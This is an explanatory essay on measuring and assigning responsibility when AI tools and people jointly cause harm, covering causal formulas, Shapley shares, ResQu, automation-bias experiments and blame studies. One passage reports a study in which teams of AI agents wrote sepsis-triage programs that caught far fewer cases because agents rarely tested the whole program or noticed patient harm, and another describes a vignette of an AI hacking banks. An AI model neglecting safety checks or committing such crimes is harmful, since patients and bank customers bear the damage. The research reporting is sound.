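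The but-for test fails when there were more causes than the harm needed. Suppose five AI statements in the file wrongly describe the patient as stable, and any three would have convinced the physician that 14 days were enough. Without any one of them, the other four would still have convinced the physician, so none of the five is a but-for cause. If the file had contained only three false statements, each would have been a but-for cause, so the test is more lenient on the file with more errors. Courts have their own ways of handling this problem when they decide legal causation.

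### How far a contribution was from being decisive

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve the problem by letting the investigator change other facts first. A contribution's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the contribution decisive. If no changes would make it decisive, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When the result is 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

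In the worked case k is 0, so the omission and both misses have a degree of 1. An investigator must remove two of the five false statements before any one of the rest becomes decisive, so each has a degree of 1/3. The degrees add up to 3 in the first case and 5/3 in the second, so they are not shares. If each contributor paid its degree times the loss, the patient in the worked case would receive 300,000 euros.

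Degrees of responsibility are more useful for finding weak points. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to measure how many failures a system can survive. If three people each compare a summary with the original file and all of them find the fall, each has a degree of 1/3 for catching it, and it would still have been caught if two of them had missed it. If only the nurse makes the comparison, the nurse's degree is 1, and the fall goes unnoticed if the nurse misses it.

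The result depends on how the investigator describes the events. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A simple model that records only who threw gives each of them a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A more detailed model also records whose rock hit, and in that model Billy's throw is not a cause. Suzy's degree rises to 1, or stays at 1/2 if the investigator rules out the possibility that Billy, who never misses, might have missed. Similarly, if a physician had settled on 14 days before opening the AI prediction, a model without times would treat the physician and the prediction alike.

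*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that also considers what is normal. This fits how people talk about causes, but in an office someone would have to decide whether "normal" means the written procedure or what staff usually do. If nurses at the insurer have stopped opening the original files, leaving one more unopened is normal by the standard of usual practice, and that should hardly count in the insurer's favour.

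Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining a person's degree of blame as their average degree of responsibility over all the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by probability. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

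The calculation can also use what a person should have known. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug endangers patients with high blood pressure has no blame if the calculation uses the doctor's own beliefs, but a great deal if it uses the beliefs a competent doctor would have held. Suppose a competent nurse would expect 5% of AI summaries to omit something that leads to an injury unless a person catches it, and would expect the supervisor to miss 80% of these omissions. The insurer's nurse then has a degree of blame of 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for passing on an unchecked summary. After the injury, the nurse's degree of responsibility is 1. With a tool that made such omissions in 30% of summaries, the degree of blame would be 0.24. Degree of blame is therefore quite good for comparing how careless two acts were, but 4% is not a sensible share of the loss to assign to the nurse.

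### The Shapley value

The Shapley value does produce shares. It comes from game theory, where it divides what a group of players achieve together. For a contributor i, it is

Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of contributors and the sum runs over every group S that excludes i. Here v(S) is 1 if the contributions in S would have been enough for the harm and 0 if not. The formula is easier to understand as a queue. Contributors arrive in random order, and the one whose arrival completes the harm takes all of it. The Shapley value is a contributor's average over all possible orders.

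If the harm needs all three contributions, the last one added completes it. Each is last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a share of 1/3. If any three of five contributions are enough, the third one added completes the harm, and each has a share of 1/5. In both cases the formula gives every contributor an equal share. It is more informative when their roles differ. Suppose the insurer has two separate rules that each end care on day 14, one based on an AI prediction and the other on a budget limit. A recorded fall exempts a patient from both, so the harm occurs only if the fall is left out of the record and at least one of the rules is in place.

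| What the harm needed | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The omission and both misses | All three | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Any three of five false statements | None | 1/3 each | 1/5 each |
| The omission and either of two limits | The omission | Omission 1, each limit 1/2 | Omission 2/3, each limit 1/6 |

Unlike AI's 50% share of the value, these figures don't depend on how much work anyone did, but they do depend on who counts as a contributor. In the first row, suppose the developer answers for the omission and the insurer employs both the nurse and the supervisor. The developer's share is one third (33,333 euros) if each employee counts separately, and one half (50,000 euros) if the insurer counts as one contributor. If the investigator adds a manager's decision to give the nurse too little time, and the harm needed that too, the developer's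 share falls from a third to a quarter (25,000 euros). Because the amounts differ this much, lawyers would have good reason to argue over who counts as a contributor.

Ye describes research suggesting that AI has limited influence on the overall direction of joint work but more on small requirements and choices, which users do not always recognise. A list of contributions that relies on what staff remember would probably leave out these small influences. A complete list is harder to use, because 15 small tools and three people form 262,144 possible groups, and the formula requires a judgement about whether each group would have caused the harm.

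In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. In their opening example, 100 fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of the fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish and concludes that restraint is pointless. If each fisherman is judged alone, none is to blame for the loss of the fish. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the blame of the whole group before dividing it. The group's blame depends on how much the members could have reduced the risk by coordinating and how burdensome that would have been.

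They chose the Shapley value because it is the only formula that meets three conditions: the individual shares must add up to the group's blame, renaming people must change nothing, and a person who adds more to the blame of every group must not receive a smaller share. In an example with a seven-member committee, five members vote against a bill that everyone wants to pass. A member who would have had to sacrifice a lot to switch votes has a blame of about 0.073, and one who would have had to sacrifice less has 0.120. A member who voted for the bill still has 0.022, because members could also have put pressure on one another. By the same reasoning, a physician who had noticed that colleagues were no longer checking summaries could have some blame for saying nothing.

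The first condition is the most doubtful. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared group responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from how its ingredients combine, so that no ingredient has a definite share of it. Thompson similarly held that harm can exceed the sum of the individual faults. The Shapley value assumes there is no such remainder, which suits a court that has to divide an entire loss but doesn't show that the assumption is true.

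### ResQu and the reviewer who follows the system

The measures so far concern a single event. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure instead how much a person contributes on average when working with a system:

ResQu = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the human's action and Y is the system's output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible result. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the human's action that remains once the system's output is known. It equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the uncertainty about both together minus the uncertainty about the output.

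Suppose an AI tool recommends a short stay in half of cases and a long one in the rest, and a physician follows it 90% of the time either way. The physician's choices are also evenly split, so H(X) is 1. H(X|Y) is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47, and because H(X) is 1, this is also the physician's ResQu. If the physician followed the tool 99% of the time, ResQu would be 0.08. It would be close to zero if staff were as closely bound to a prediction as the reported target in the UnitedHealth dispute suggests.

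Douer and Meyer modeled a weapon system whose operator has the final word. They found that the operator's responsibility fell below 20% when the system was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was very close to zero when it was more than three times as good. Even with the better system, responsibility rose to 40–50% when the operator weighed false alarms against missed targets very differently from the designers. They conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading, because a person with the final word may still contribute almost nothing to the decision.

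This seems right as a warning about rules that only require a human reviewer. But ResQu has a serious flaw as a score for individual reviewers, because it counts any departure from the system's output as a contribution. A physician who tossed a coin would score 1, the maximum, and one who overrode 10% of recommendations at random would score 0.47, the same as one who overrode the 10% that were wrong. A physician who did the opposite of every recommendation would score 0, the same as one who always followed them. Douer and Meyer's weapon model assumes a rational operator, who would do none of these things, but we can't assume the same of staff who know the insurer is watching their scores.

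Agreement with an AI tool is also ambiguous. A physician who reads every file and reaches the same correct answer as the tool has a ResQu of 0, even if the tool made no difference to the physician's choice. *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs* (Khosrowi, Finn and Clark, 2024) offers a better account. It discusses credit for images and texts made with AI, and it counts control that a person didn't have to use. Someone who gets the right image at the first attempt was still in control if they would have successfully corrected a wrong one. Similarly, a physician who would have overruled a bad prediction had control even in a month when the tool made none. Khosrowi and colleagues admit that it is difficult to find out what a person would have done.

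ResQu also changes with the mix of cases. If the AI tool recommends a short stay in 95% of cases instead of 50%, a physician who follows it 99% of the time scores 0.25 instead of 0.08, despite being no more independent. Comparing two offices by their scores would therefore be unfair unless their tools recommend short stays at similar rates.

### The dairy operator

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor signals that one of 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. An operator who trusts the alert then ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Going to look inside the container takes 15 minutes and, if the alert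 was correct, costs 750 shekels in lost production.

The alerts are correct 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty with 90% accuracy. Even when an operator believes that the container is full, the chance that it is empty is still about 99.8%. Trusting the alert then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, against almost 750 for going to look. The best policy is always to press the button, so the alert fully determines the action and the operator's ResQu is zero. (The paper misprints the numerator of the formula as H(X,Y) − H(X), but this does not affect the result.)

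The researchers then described three incidents to five people at the factory. In the first, the operator trusted a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held the operator fully responsible, and a production worker took a similar view. The fifth participant, a control-room operator, rated the responsibility as low. In the second incident, the loss was 2,000 shekels and the alert had seemed more plausible. The supervisor and the two managers held the operator only partly responsible. In the third, the operator doubted a correct alert and went to look. Most of the five approved, but three still held the operator responsible for the delay.

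An operator could therefore be blamed both for trusting the system and for checking it. Five people are too few to show how common this is, and Douer and colleagues call the ratings anecdotal.

The zero may also be too low, because the calculation considers only pressing the button or going to look. Several respondents said that in the first incident the operator should have consulted the shift supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier and was away from the control room. If a phone call cost less than about 11 shekels and settled the matter, it would have been worth making whenever the operator had doubts. Obeying every alert would then no longer have been the best policy, and the operator's contribution would have been small but not zero.

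### Judging a single decision

ResQu cannot assess a single past decision because it uses entropy, which describes what happens over many decisions. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for single events. One compares the probabilities a person would reach from the system's information alone, from their own information alone, and from both. The human contribution is greater the further the combined probabilities are from those based on the system's information, relative to their distance from those based on the person's own.

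The other measure, how reasonable the action was, equals e^U(chosen) / e^U(best), where U is the expected benefit of an action given what the person knew. The best action scores 1 and worse ones score less, so a physician who overrides sound advice at random no longer scores well. But the score depends on the unit of U. If the chosen action's expected benefit is 1,000 euros less than the best one's, it scores 0.37 when U is in thousands of euros and practically 0 when U is in euros, so someone must fix the scale before looking at the case.

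In the worked case, the physician would probably do well on this measure, because it judges the physician only by the information available. A 14-day stay may have been the best choice given a file that did not mention the fall. The measure is fair to the physician, but it leaves open whether the physician should have looked for more information.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) adds a standard for what each party could be expected to know or do. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that describes how each variable depends on others, so that a researcher can change one and calculate the effect. In the system it examines, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes uncertain ones to a human. The paper first measures how much this arrangement raises the probability of an error compared with letting the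 human decide everything, and can discount the result for cost savings. It then sorts individual errors by whether the human alone would also have made them and whether the AI had flagged the case.

The researchers tested this on a set of 5,863 chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia. The system made 158 errors.

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---:|---|
| The human would have avoided it | 73 | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |
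| The human would have made it too, and the AI did not flag it | 83 | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |
| The human would have made it too, and the AI flagged it | 2 | The human |

The experiment used a stronger image-recognition model in place of a human doctor, so the figures illustrate the method but provide little evidence about medicine.

The 83 errors are the most interesting because flagging them would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues openly depart from causal responsibility for these errors. They argue that an AI system should flag a case for a human whenever the human might do better, and they hold the system and its designer to that standard whether or not flagging would have prevented the error. This gives designers a good reason to improve flagging, but it would be odd to make them pay for an injury that a doctor would have caused anyway.

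Qi and colleagues also object that the Shapley value can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. This criticism is fair if v measures the work done, but much weaker if v records only whether the harm occurred, as in the examples above, because useful work then adds nothing to anyone's share of the blame.

Qi and colleagues' model fits the insurer's process only loosely. Under the model, the omission was avoidable if a nurse writing the summary by hand would have included the fall. But in the model, either the AI or a human decides each case, while at the insurer a nurse checked every summary and two more people worked on the result. The researchers leave sequences of decisions to later research.

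### Running the process again

Later work has examined such sequences mostly in teams of AI agents, where a researcher can rerun a step. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), for instance, measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts when one step of a failed run is rerun, and it uses the Shapley value for steps that interact. It checks its results against artificial failures with known causes. *AUDITA* (2026) includes a simulated facility with several robots, in which exact reruns establish each robot's true degree of responsibility. A method's error is the total difference between the degrees it reports and the true ones.

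Rerunning seems better than asking a language model to read the log and identify the cause. According to *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), language models do this poorly and often confuse symptoms with causes. Symptoms are easy to mistake for causes because, as the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) explains, an agent's action often affects the outcome through other agents' responses. At the insurer, the omission caused harm through the physician's assessment, where the mistake first became visible. The failed step may also not be a decision, and *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) tries to separate losses caused by financial agents' decisions from those caused by infrastructure faults.

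An investigator could put the fall back into the summary and rerun the insurer's prediction tool, but could not make the physician forget the case. A panel of other physicians could provide an estimate of how the omission affected the recommendation. Suppose 35 of 50 physicians recommend a longer stay when the summary mentions the fall, and 10 of another 50 do when it doesn't. Mentioning the fall then raises the chance of recommending a longer stay from 20% to 70%. This would be much better evidence than the physician's own account after the injury, though the panel would not be working under the insurer's targets and deadlines.

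People may also behave differently once they know how a measure works. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models agents that weigh their rewards against the responsibility they expect to bear, such as vehicles choosing between a shorter journey and a lower risk of collision. This could help by making people more careful, but a reviewer judged by ResQu could find it easier to override a few recommendations at random than to take more care.

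An accurate measure of causal contribution does not settle who should answer for it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) treats assigning responsibility as a separate step. In its example of an agent that navigates websites, a user who neither authorised the action nor was warned of the risk bears almost no responsibility. Precise shares can be calculated only after someone decides how much weight to give each aspect of responsibility, and rerunning the system cannot determine those weights.

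### Whether causes come in degrees

Some philosophers doubt that there is anything for these formulas to measure. In Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, Carolina Sartorio considers a dish made with black beans and a little cilantro. The beans make up more of the dish, but they could be replaced, while nothing else would do in place of the cilantro. Which ingredient contributes more depends on whether one looks at size or necessity, and Sartorio sees no good way to combine the two into a single ranking.

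The insurer's process has the same structure. The physician's assessment is a large contribution, but any other physician with the same file might have written it. Payments could not stop without a signature, even though signing contributes very little. A but-for test would identify the signature as the cause, while most people would probably say that the assessment contributed more.

Sartorio's longer paper, *More of a Cause?* (2020), concerns the ethics of war, where some writers hold that a person's liability to attack depends on how much they contributed to an unjust threat. A reply, *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, starts from ordinary judgements, for example that moonshine was more a cause of someone's drunkenness than light beer was. Alex Kaiserman takes a position between the two. He holds that several events cause an outcome together,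 as several people surround a tree together. It makes no sense to say that one person surrounded the tree more than another, but one person can still have contributed more to surrounding it.

Sartorio's argument is less of a problem for dividing a loss than it may seem. Two measures can disagree and both be useful, just as one city can be larger by area and another by population. But an expert who told a court that the AI tool was "one third of the cause" would be hiding the choice of formula behind that figure. The expert should name the formula, list the contributors and explain why that formula suits the purpose, since another might give a different answer.

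### Role maps

Responsibility can also be analysed without numbers. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, map who has which duty, using statements of the form "Actor(A) is responsible for Occurrence(O)". An actor can be a person, an organisation or an AI system. Arrows show who uses whose output and who is subordinate to whom. A team of experts then uses a list of prompts to check whether each task might be missing, late, incorrect, duplicated, given to the wrong person or too much for the person who has it.

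Ryan and colleagues applied the method to the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. The car's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, and lost the record of her path each time, so its warning to the safety driver came late. The map links this late warning to the driver's late reaction, and links both to Uber's weak risk analysis and poor monitoring of drivers. They list seven causal contributions to the crash, including four failures by Uber that no court tested.

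A role map could not be used to divide the 100,000 euros, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that judgements about who is accountable may be highly subjective. But an organisation can draw one before anyone is hurt, whereas a causal formula can be applied only once there is an outcome. A map of the insurer's process would show the nurse checking and completing the summary, and the physician and the supervisor both using the result. The prompt "missing" should then lead someone to ask who compares the summary with the original file. If nobody does, the insurer can give the nurse that task and the time to do it.

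## How people review AI output and whom observers blame

A role map can assign a nurse to compare an AI summary with the original file, but it doesn't show how well the nurse will do it. Researchers have tested how people behave when they check a machine's work and asked whom people blame when the checking fails. These results should be read together because a court or an employer that relies on intuition could blame a reviewer who had very little influence on the decision.

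### Reviewers who follow biased advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a hiring experiment led from the University of Washington, shows how strong this bias can be. In the experiment, 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. They had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. They saw no AI recommendations in one scenario, neutral ones in another, and in two more, recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured one racial group moderately or severely.

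Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI system favoured a group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. They also followed recommendations that ran against common racial stereotypes, so their existing prejudices can't fully explain their choices.

The researchers matched the candidates' work histories for quality. This isolates the effect of the recommendations, but it also means that participants who used them as a tie-breaker did not pick a worse candidate in any single scenario. The discrimination shows only when the choices are added up. People would probably follow the advice less often if a CV plainly contradicted it, but the insurer's physician had no such contradiction to notice.

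The participants' opinion of the recommendations affected how closely they followed them, but under certain conditions the recommendations still influenced people who considered them poor or unimportant. These people may not have noticed the influence, or they may not have wanted to admit it. An investigator should therefore be cautious when a reviewer says that the AI output made no difference.

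### Reviewers who overrule good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students played a factory inspector who judges items by the height of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items were taller on average, but their heights overlapped with those of intact items. An alert system also classified each item, and the screen then showed whether the student had decided correctly.

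Half of the students worked with rectangles that were hard to tell apart. Alone, they could have sorted about 69% of the items correctly, while the better alert system got 87% right. Together they performed at a level equivalent to roughly 84%, which was better than the students alone but slightly worse than if they had always followed the system. Their ResQu score for human contribution was 46%, while the best strategy would have produced 12%. Rewarding human influence for its own sake would therefore have meant rewarding these students for adding errors.

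These students had a fairly good idea of how much they were contributing. Across six conditions in two experiments, the average ratings of their own contribution correlated at 0.94 with the averages of their measured contribution. But the ratings depended more on how good the system seemed than on what the students had done with it. The students had also learned the right answer after each of 200 decisions. A physician who ends a patient's care may never hear what happened next, and so has much less chance to find out whose judgement was better.

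The hiring study and the factory task don't contradict each other. The hiring participants had little reason to prefer one candidate, so a recommendation could decide their choice, whereas the students could see a rectangle and form their own opinion. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two experiments differed in many other ways.

### What makes people check

Wilson and colleagues found that participants who took an implicit association test before choosing candidates were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. The test uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status. Previous experience with hiring or AI made no detectable difference, so employing experienced reviewers may not be enough.

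A test of this kind draws attention to one bias, and it would do little to help a nurse notice that a fall had been left out. Explanations of the AI output are a more general remedy, but their record is mixed. Wilson and colleagues review earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes reduced overreliance and were more useful on hard tasks, but the effect depended heavily on the type of explanation.

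People may also check poorly because of diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task each feel less responsible for it. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, describes how people may unconsciously delegate responsibility to software much as they do to colleagues. At the insurer, the nurse could assume that the physician will notice anything important, while the physician assumes that the nurse already has.

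The most detailed recent evidence on diffusion of responsibility concerns AI agents rather than people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming task either to a single agent or to a team of nine, in which one agent managed and eight each wrote a part. The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set targets of catching at least 95% of cases and spending an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

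With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by one agent. The gap was only about 1 point with one less capable model and 5 points with another. However, more capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

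To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. On the sepsis task, single agents led by an average of 24 points. After the researchers accounted for the three behaviours, the lead was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The same behaviours explained much less on the news task.

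Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program. The specification alone barely affected testing, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious.

All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and agents don't get tired or worry about annoying a colleague, so the figures can't be applied to an office. The remedy is still worth trying with people. An insurer could make one employee responsible for the whole decision, with access to the original file and the power to change any document. An additional approver, by contrast, would probably look only at the latest draft.

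### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the damage and the technology's reputation is protected. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, notes in its summary of the idea that this can happen by accident or by design.

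Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents and the press coverage of them. Such cases can show that people blame the operator, but not how readily they do so in general. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested this with 250 people in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022). In their story, a car has driven itself for a long time when it reaches a situation it cannot handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to, and the car crashes. Different participants read that the driver had been attentive, had chosen to use the entertainment system, or had started daydreaming.

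On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver and its manufacturer about 56 points less. They understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to prevent the crash, but this did not lead them to blame the driver less or the manufacturer more. They also blamed a daydreaming driver about as much as one who had chosen to read the news.

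This is close to what Elish describes, although the question about responsibility was deliberately broad. Some participants may have meant that watching the road was the driver's job, as manufacturers' terms of use also say. That isn't irrational, because a person can have a duty and fail in it. But the manufacturer assigned that duty, and people are known to be bad at watching a machine that almost never fails.

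Adding a human supervisor may protect the other parties from blame. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants considered the supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI system was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. They considered the other parties that could be liable less responsible, and less deserving of punishment, when the system was supervised. An organisation that appoints a reviewer could therefore attract less blame, even if the reviewer can't do much.

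Some evidence doesn't fit the crumple zone idea. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had violated a norm, and in the first two studies it made no difference whether that was a human or a machine. In the third, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

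These results may be compatible with those of Beckers and colleagues, because a driver who doesn't take over has visibly broken a rule, while readers may regard the car's request for help as a known limitation. If so, an organisation strongly influences whom people blame when it writes detailed duties for its staff but no standard for its software. The insurer's procedure requires a nurse to check and complete the summary, so a missed fall looks like the nurse's failure. If no document specifies what the summary tool must include, the tool's omission of the fall breaks no rule.

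A party's position in the chain may also affect how much blame it receives. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes scenarios in which one party asks another to generate money and the second party independently decides to hack banks. Participants assigned more causality and blame to the party that did the hacking, whether it was a human or an AI system. But that party had also come up with the crime, so the result could reflect its acting last, its making the worst choice, or both. The insurer's case differs because the supervisor acted last but may have chosen only the wording.

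An employee who says the software recommended a decision is unlikely to get much sympathy. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had acted selfishly on advice from a human or an AI. On a scale where higher scores placed more responsibility on the adviser, the average was about 38 for human advisers and 36 for AI. The difference is tiny, and participants did not punish people any less for following human advice.

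### Watching someone else work with a machine

Managers usually judge reviewers by observing the work rather than doing it. At the Israeli cheese factory, managers had blamed an operator for trusting an alert that was almost always right, so *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) tested whether watching distorts people's judgement. The study paired 60 students and reused the factory inspection task. One student, the actor, made the decisions while the other watched. Both then rated the actor's contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

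| | Accurate system | Less accurate system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actor's ResQu score under the best strategy | 12% | 69% |
| Actor's measured ResQu score | 49% | 81% |
| Actors' rating of their own contribution | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Observers' rating of the actor's contribution | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Overall, people did not assign others more responsibility than themselves. Observers rated responsibility higher than actors did when the system was accurate, and slightly lower when it was less accurate. Observers also distinguished less between the two systems than actors did. Douer and Meyer conclude that observers paid too little attention to what each system could do, and warn that managers may blame employees who were right to trust a good system.

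The warning is sensible, but the observers in this experiment may have judged at least as well as the actors. The actors overruled the accurate system far more than they should have, and their measured contribution was only about 40% lower with it than with the other system. Counted from the bottom of the scale, the observers' ratings were about a third lower, and the actors' own ratings were more than 50% lower. This comparison is rough because ratings don't convert neatly into percentages, but it is a reason not to assume that the person doing the work knows best how much they contributed.

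Observers also differ among themselves. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, showed 50 people 16 simulated car trips that a human and an AI system shared. The human knew which roads were closed, while the AI system knew where traffic was heavy. Partway through each trip, the human decided who would drive the rest. Every trip ended late, and participants rated how responsible each driver was. The researchers' model predicts the human's rating as

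a + bE + cP + dEP

where E is how likely the human was to make the other choice, given what they knew, and P is the probability that the other choice would have got them there on time. The researchers estimated a, b, c and d from the ratings.

Participants held the human more responsible than the AI system, which seems reasonable, as the human had the final say over who drove. The full model's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the average ratings of the human's responsibility, compared with 0.38 for a simpler model that used only time at the wheel. But the simpler model best predicted the ratings of 21 of the 50 participants, and the full model those of only three. Participants therefore had different ideas of what makes someone responsible, which the average doesn't show, and members of a jury would probably differ too.

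The researchers also compared pairs of trips that looked identical, except that in one trip the other choice would have succeeded. That difference is decisive under the but-for test, but it raised the human's rating by only about 6 points out of 100, which was within the margin of error. Participants had to work out for themselves what would have happened, which may be why so many gave it little weight.

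### Radiologists before mock jurors

Blame has direct consequences in malpractice trials. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. One of the two cases involved a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The scan and the mistake were the same in every version of the case, and only the information about AI changed.

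| What jurors read about AI | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | About 33% |
| AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

A correct AI warning therefore made the radiologist look worse. This is partly fair, because someone who ignores a warning had a better chance to avoid the mistake. But a warning is less informative if the system raises many false alarms, and jurors can't judge that without knowing its error rates. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, suspects that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

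The same team then varied how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who found nothing on a scan that AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% considered the radiologist negligent when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI warning. The share was 53% when the radiologist had also read it before the warning. In both versions, the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion and the patient suffered the same brain damage.

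The jurors' judgment may have been reasonable, because the legal question was whether the radiologist had taken enough care, and reading a scan twice looks more careful. However, a hospital could introduce a second reading mainly to influence juries, whether or not it helps patients. The experiment did not test whether a second reading helps patients. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when AI also misses the abnormality, a situation closer to the insurer's case.

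All these studies of blame used short stories or simulations that settled the important facts in advance. Readers knew that the driver was daydreaming or that the bleeding was visible, whereas a real investigation would have to establish these facts. The mock jurors had no witnesses to question. Real jurors also hear instructions from a judge and argue with one another, which might weaken or strengthen their first impressions. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which details affect people's judgement than of how often real radiologists would lose in court.

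### What an approval reveals

Given these results, a single recorded approval is weak evidence that a person influenced the decision. If 5% of AI summaries contain a serious omission, a nurse who compares each summary with the file and catches 80% of the omissions still approves 96% of the summaries. A nurse who never opens a file approves all of them. Seeing one approval therefore barely helps an investigator tell which nurse gave it.

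An approved error is more informative. The careful nurse lets through 20% of serious omissions, and the careless one lets through all of them. If both kinds of nurse seemed equally likely beforehand, an approved omission raises the probability that the nurse was careless to about 83%. That leaves a one in six chance that the nurse checked properly but didn't notice the fall had been left out, which is too much doubt to blame someone based on the approval alone.

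A series of approvals is better evidence of whether a nurse reviews carefully than a single approval. The careful nurse would have only about a 2% chance of finding nothing to correct in 100 summaries in a row. An insurer could also insert known omissions into practice files and count how many each nurse finds. This would test whether the nurses have enough time as well as whether they are careful. If every nurse misses most of the omissions, the fault probably lies in the workload the insurer set.

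Intuitive blame is no better as a measure of contribution. The Shapley value assigned a third each to the AI omission, the nurse's miss and the supervisor's miss, but observers could easily put most of the blame on the nurse, who had an explicit duty to check, or on the supervisor, whose name is on the letter. It is hard to predict which person they would blame more, because no experiment described here involved three employees and a fact missing from the file. A tribunal could reduce the effect of a first impression by establishing what each person could see and how much time they had before asking who was at fault.

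Whoever assigns responsibility should also be told how often the summary tool leaves out important facts. Jurors were more lenient towards radiologists when told the AI system's error rate. But this kind of information could also count against a nurse who never opened the file, and against an insurer that gave nurses too little time to read it.

How observers assign blame can in turn change what reviewers do. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, says radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. They may then order further scans that patients don't need. At the insurer, a physician who expects blame for overruling a prediction would tend to accept the prediction, making the physician's approval even weaker evidence of independent judgement.

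## Dividing a loss among several contributors

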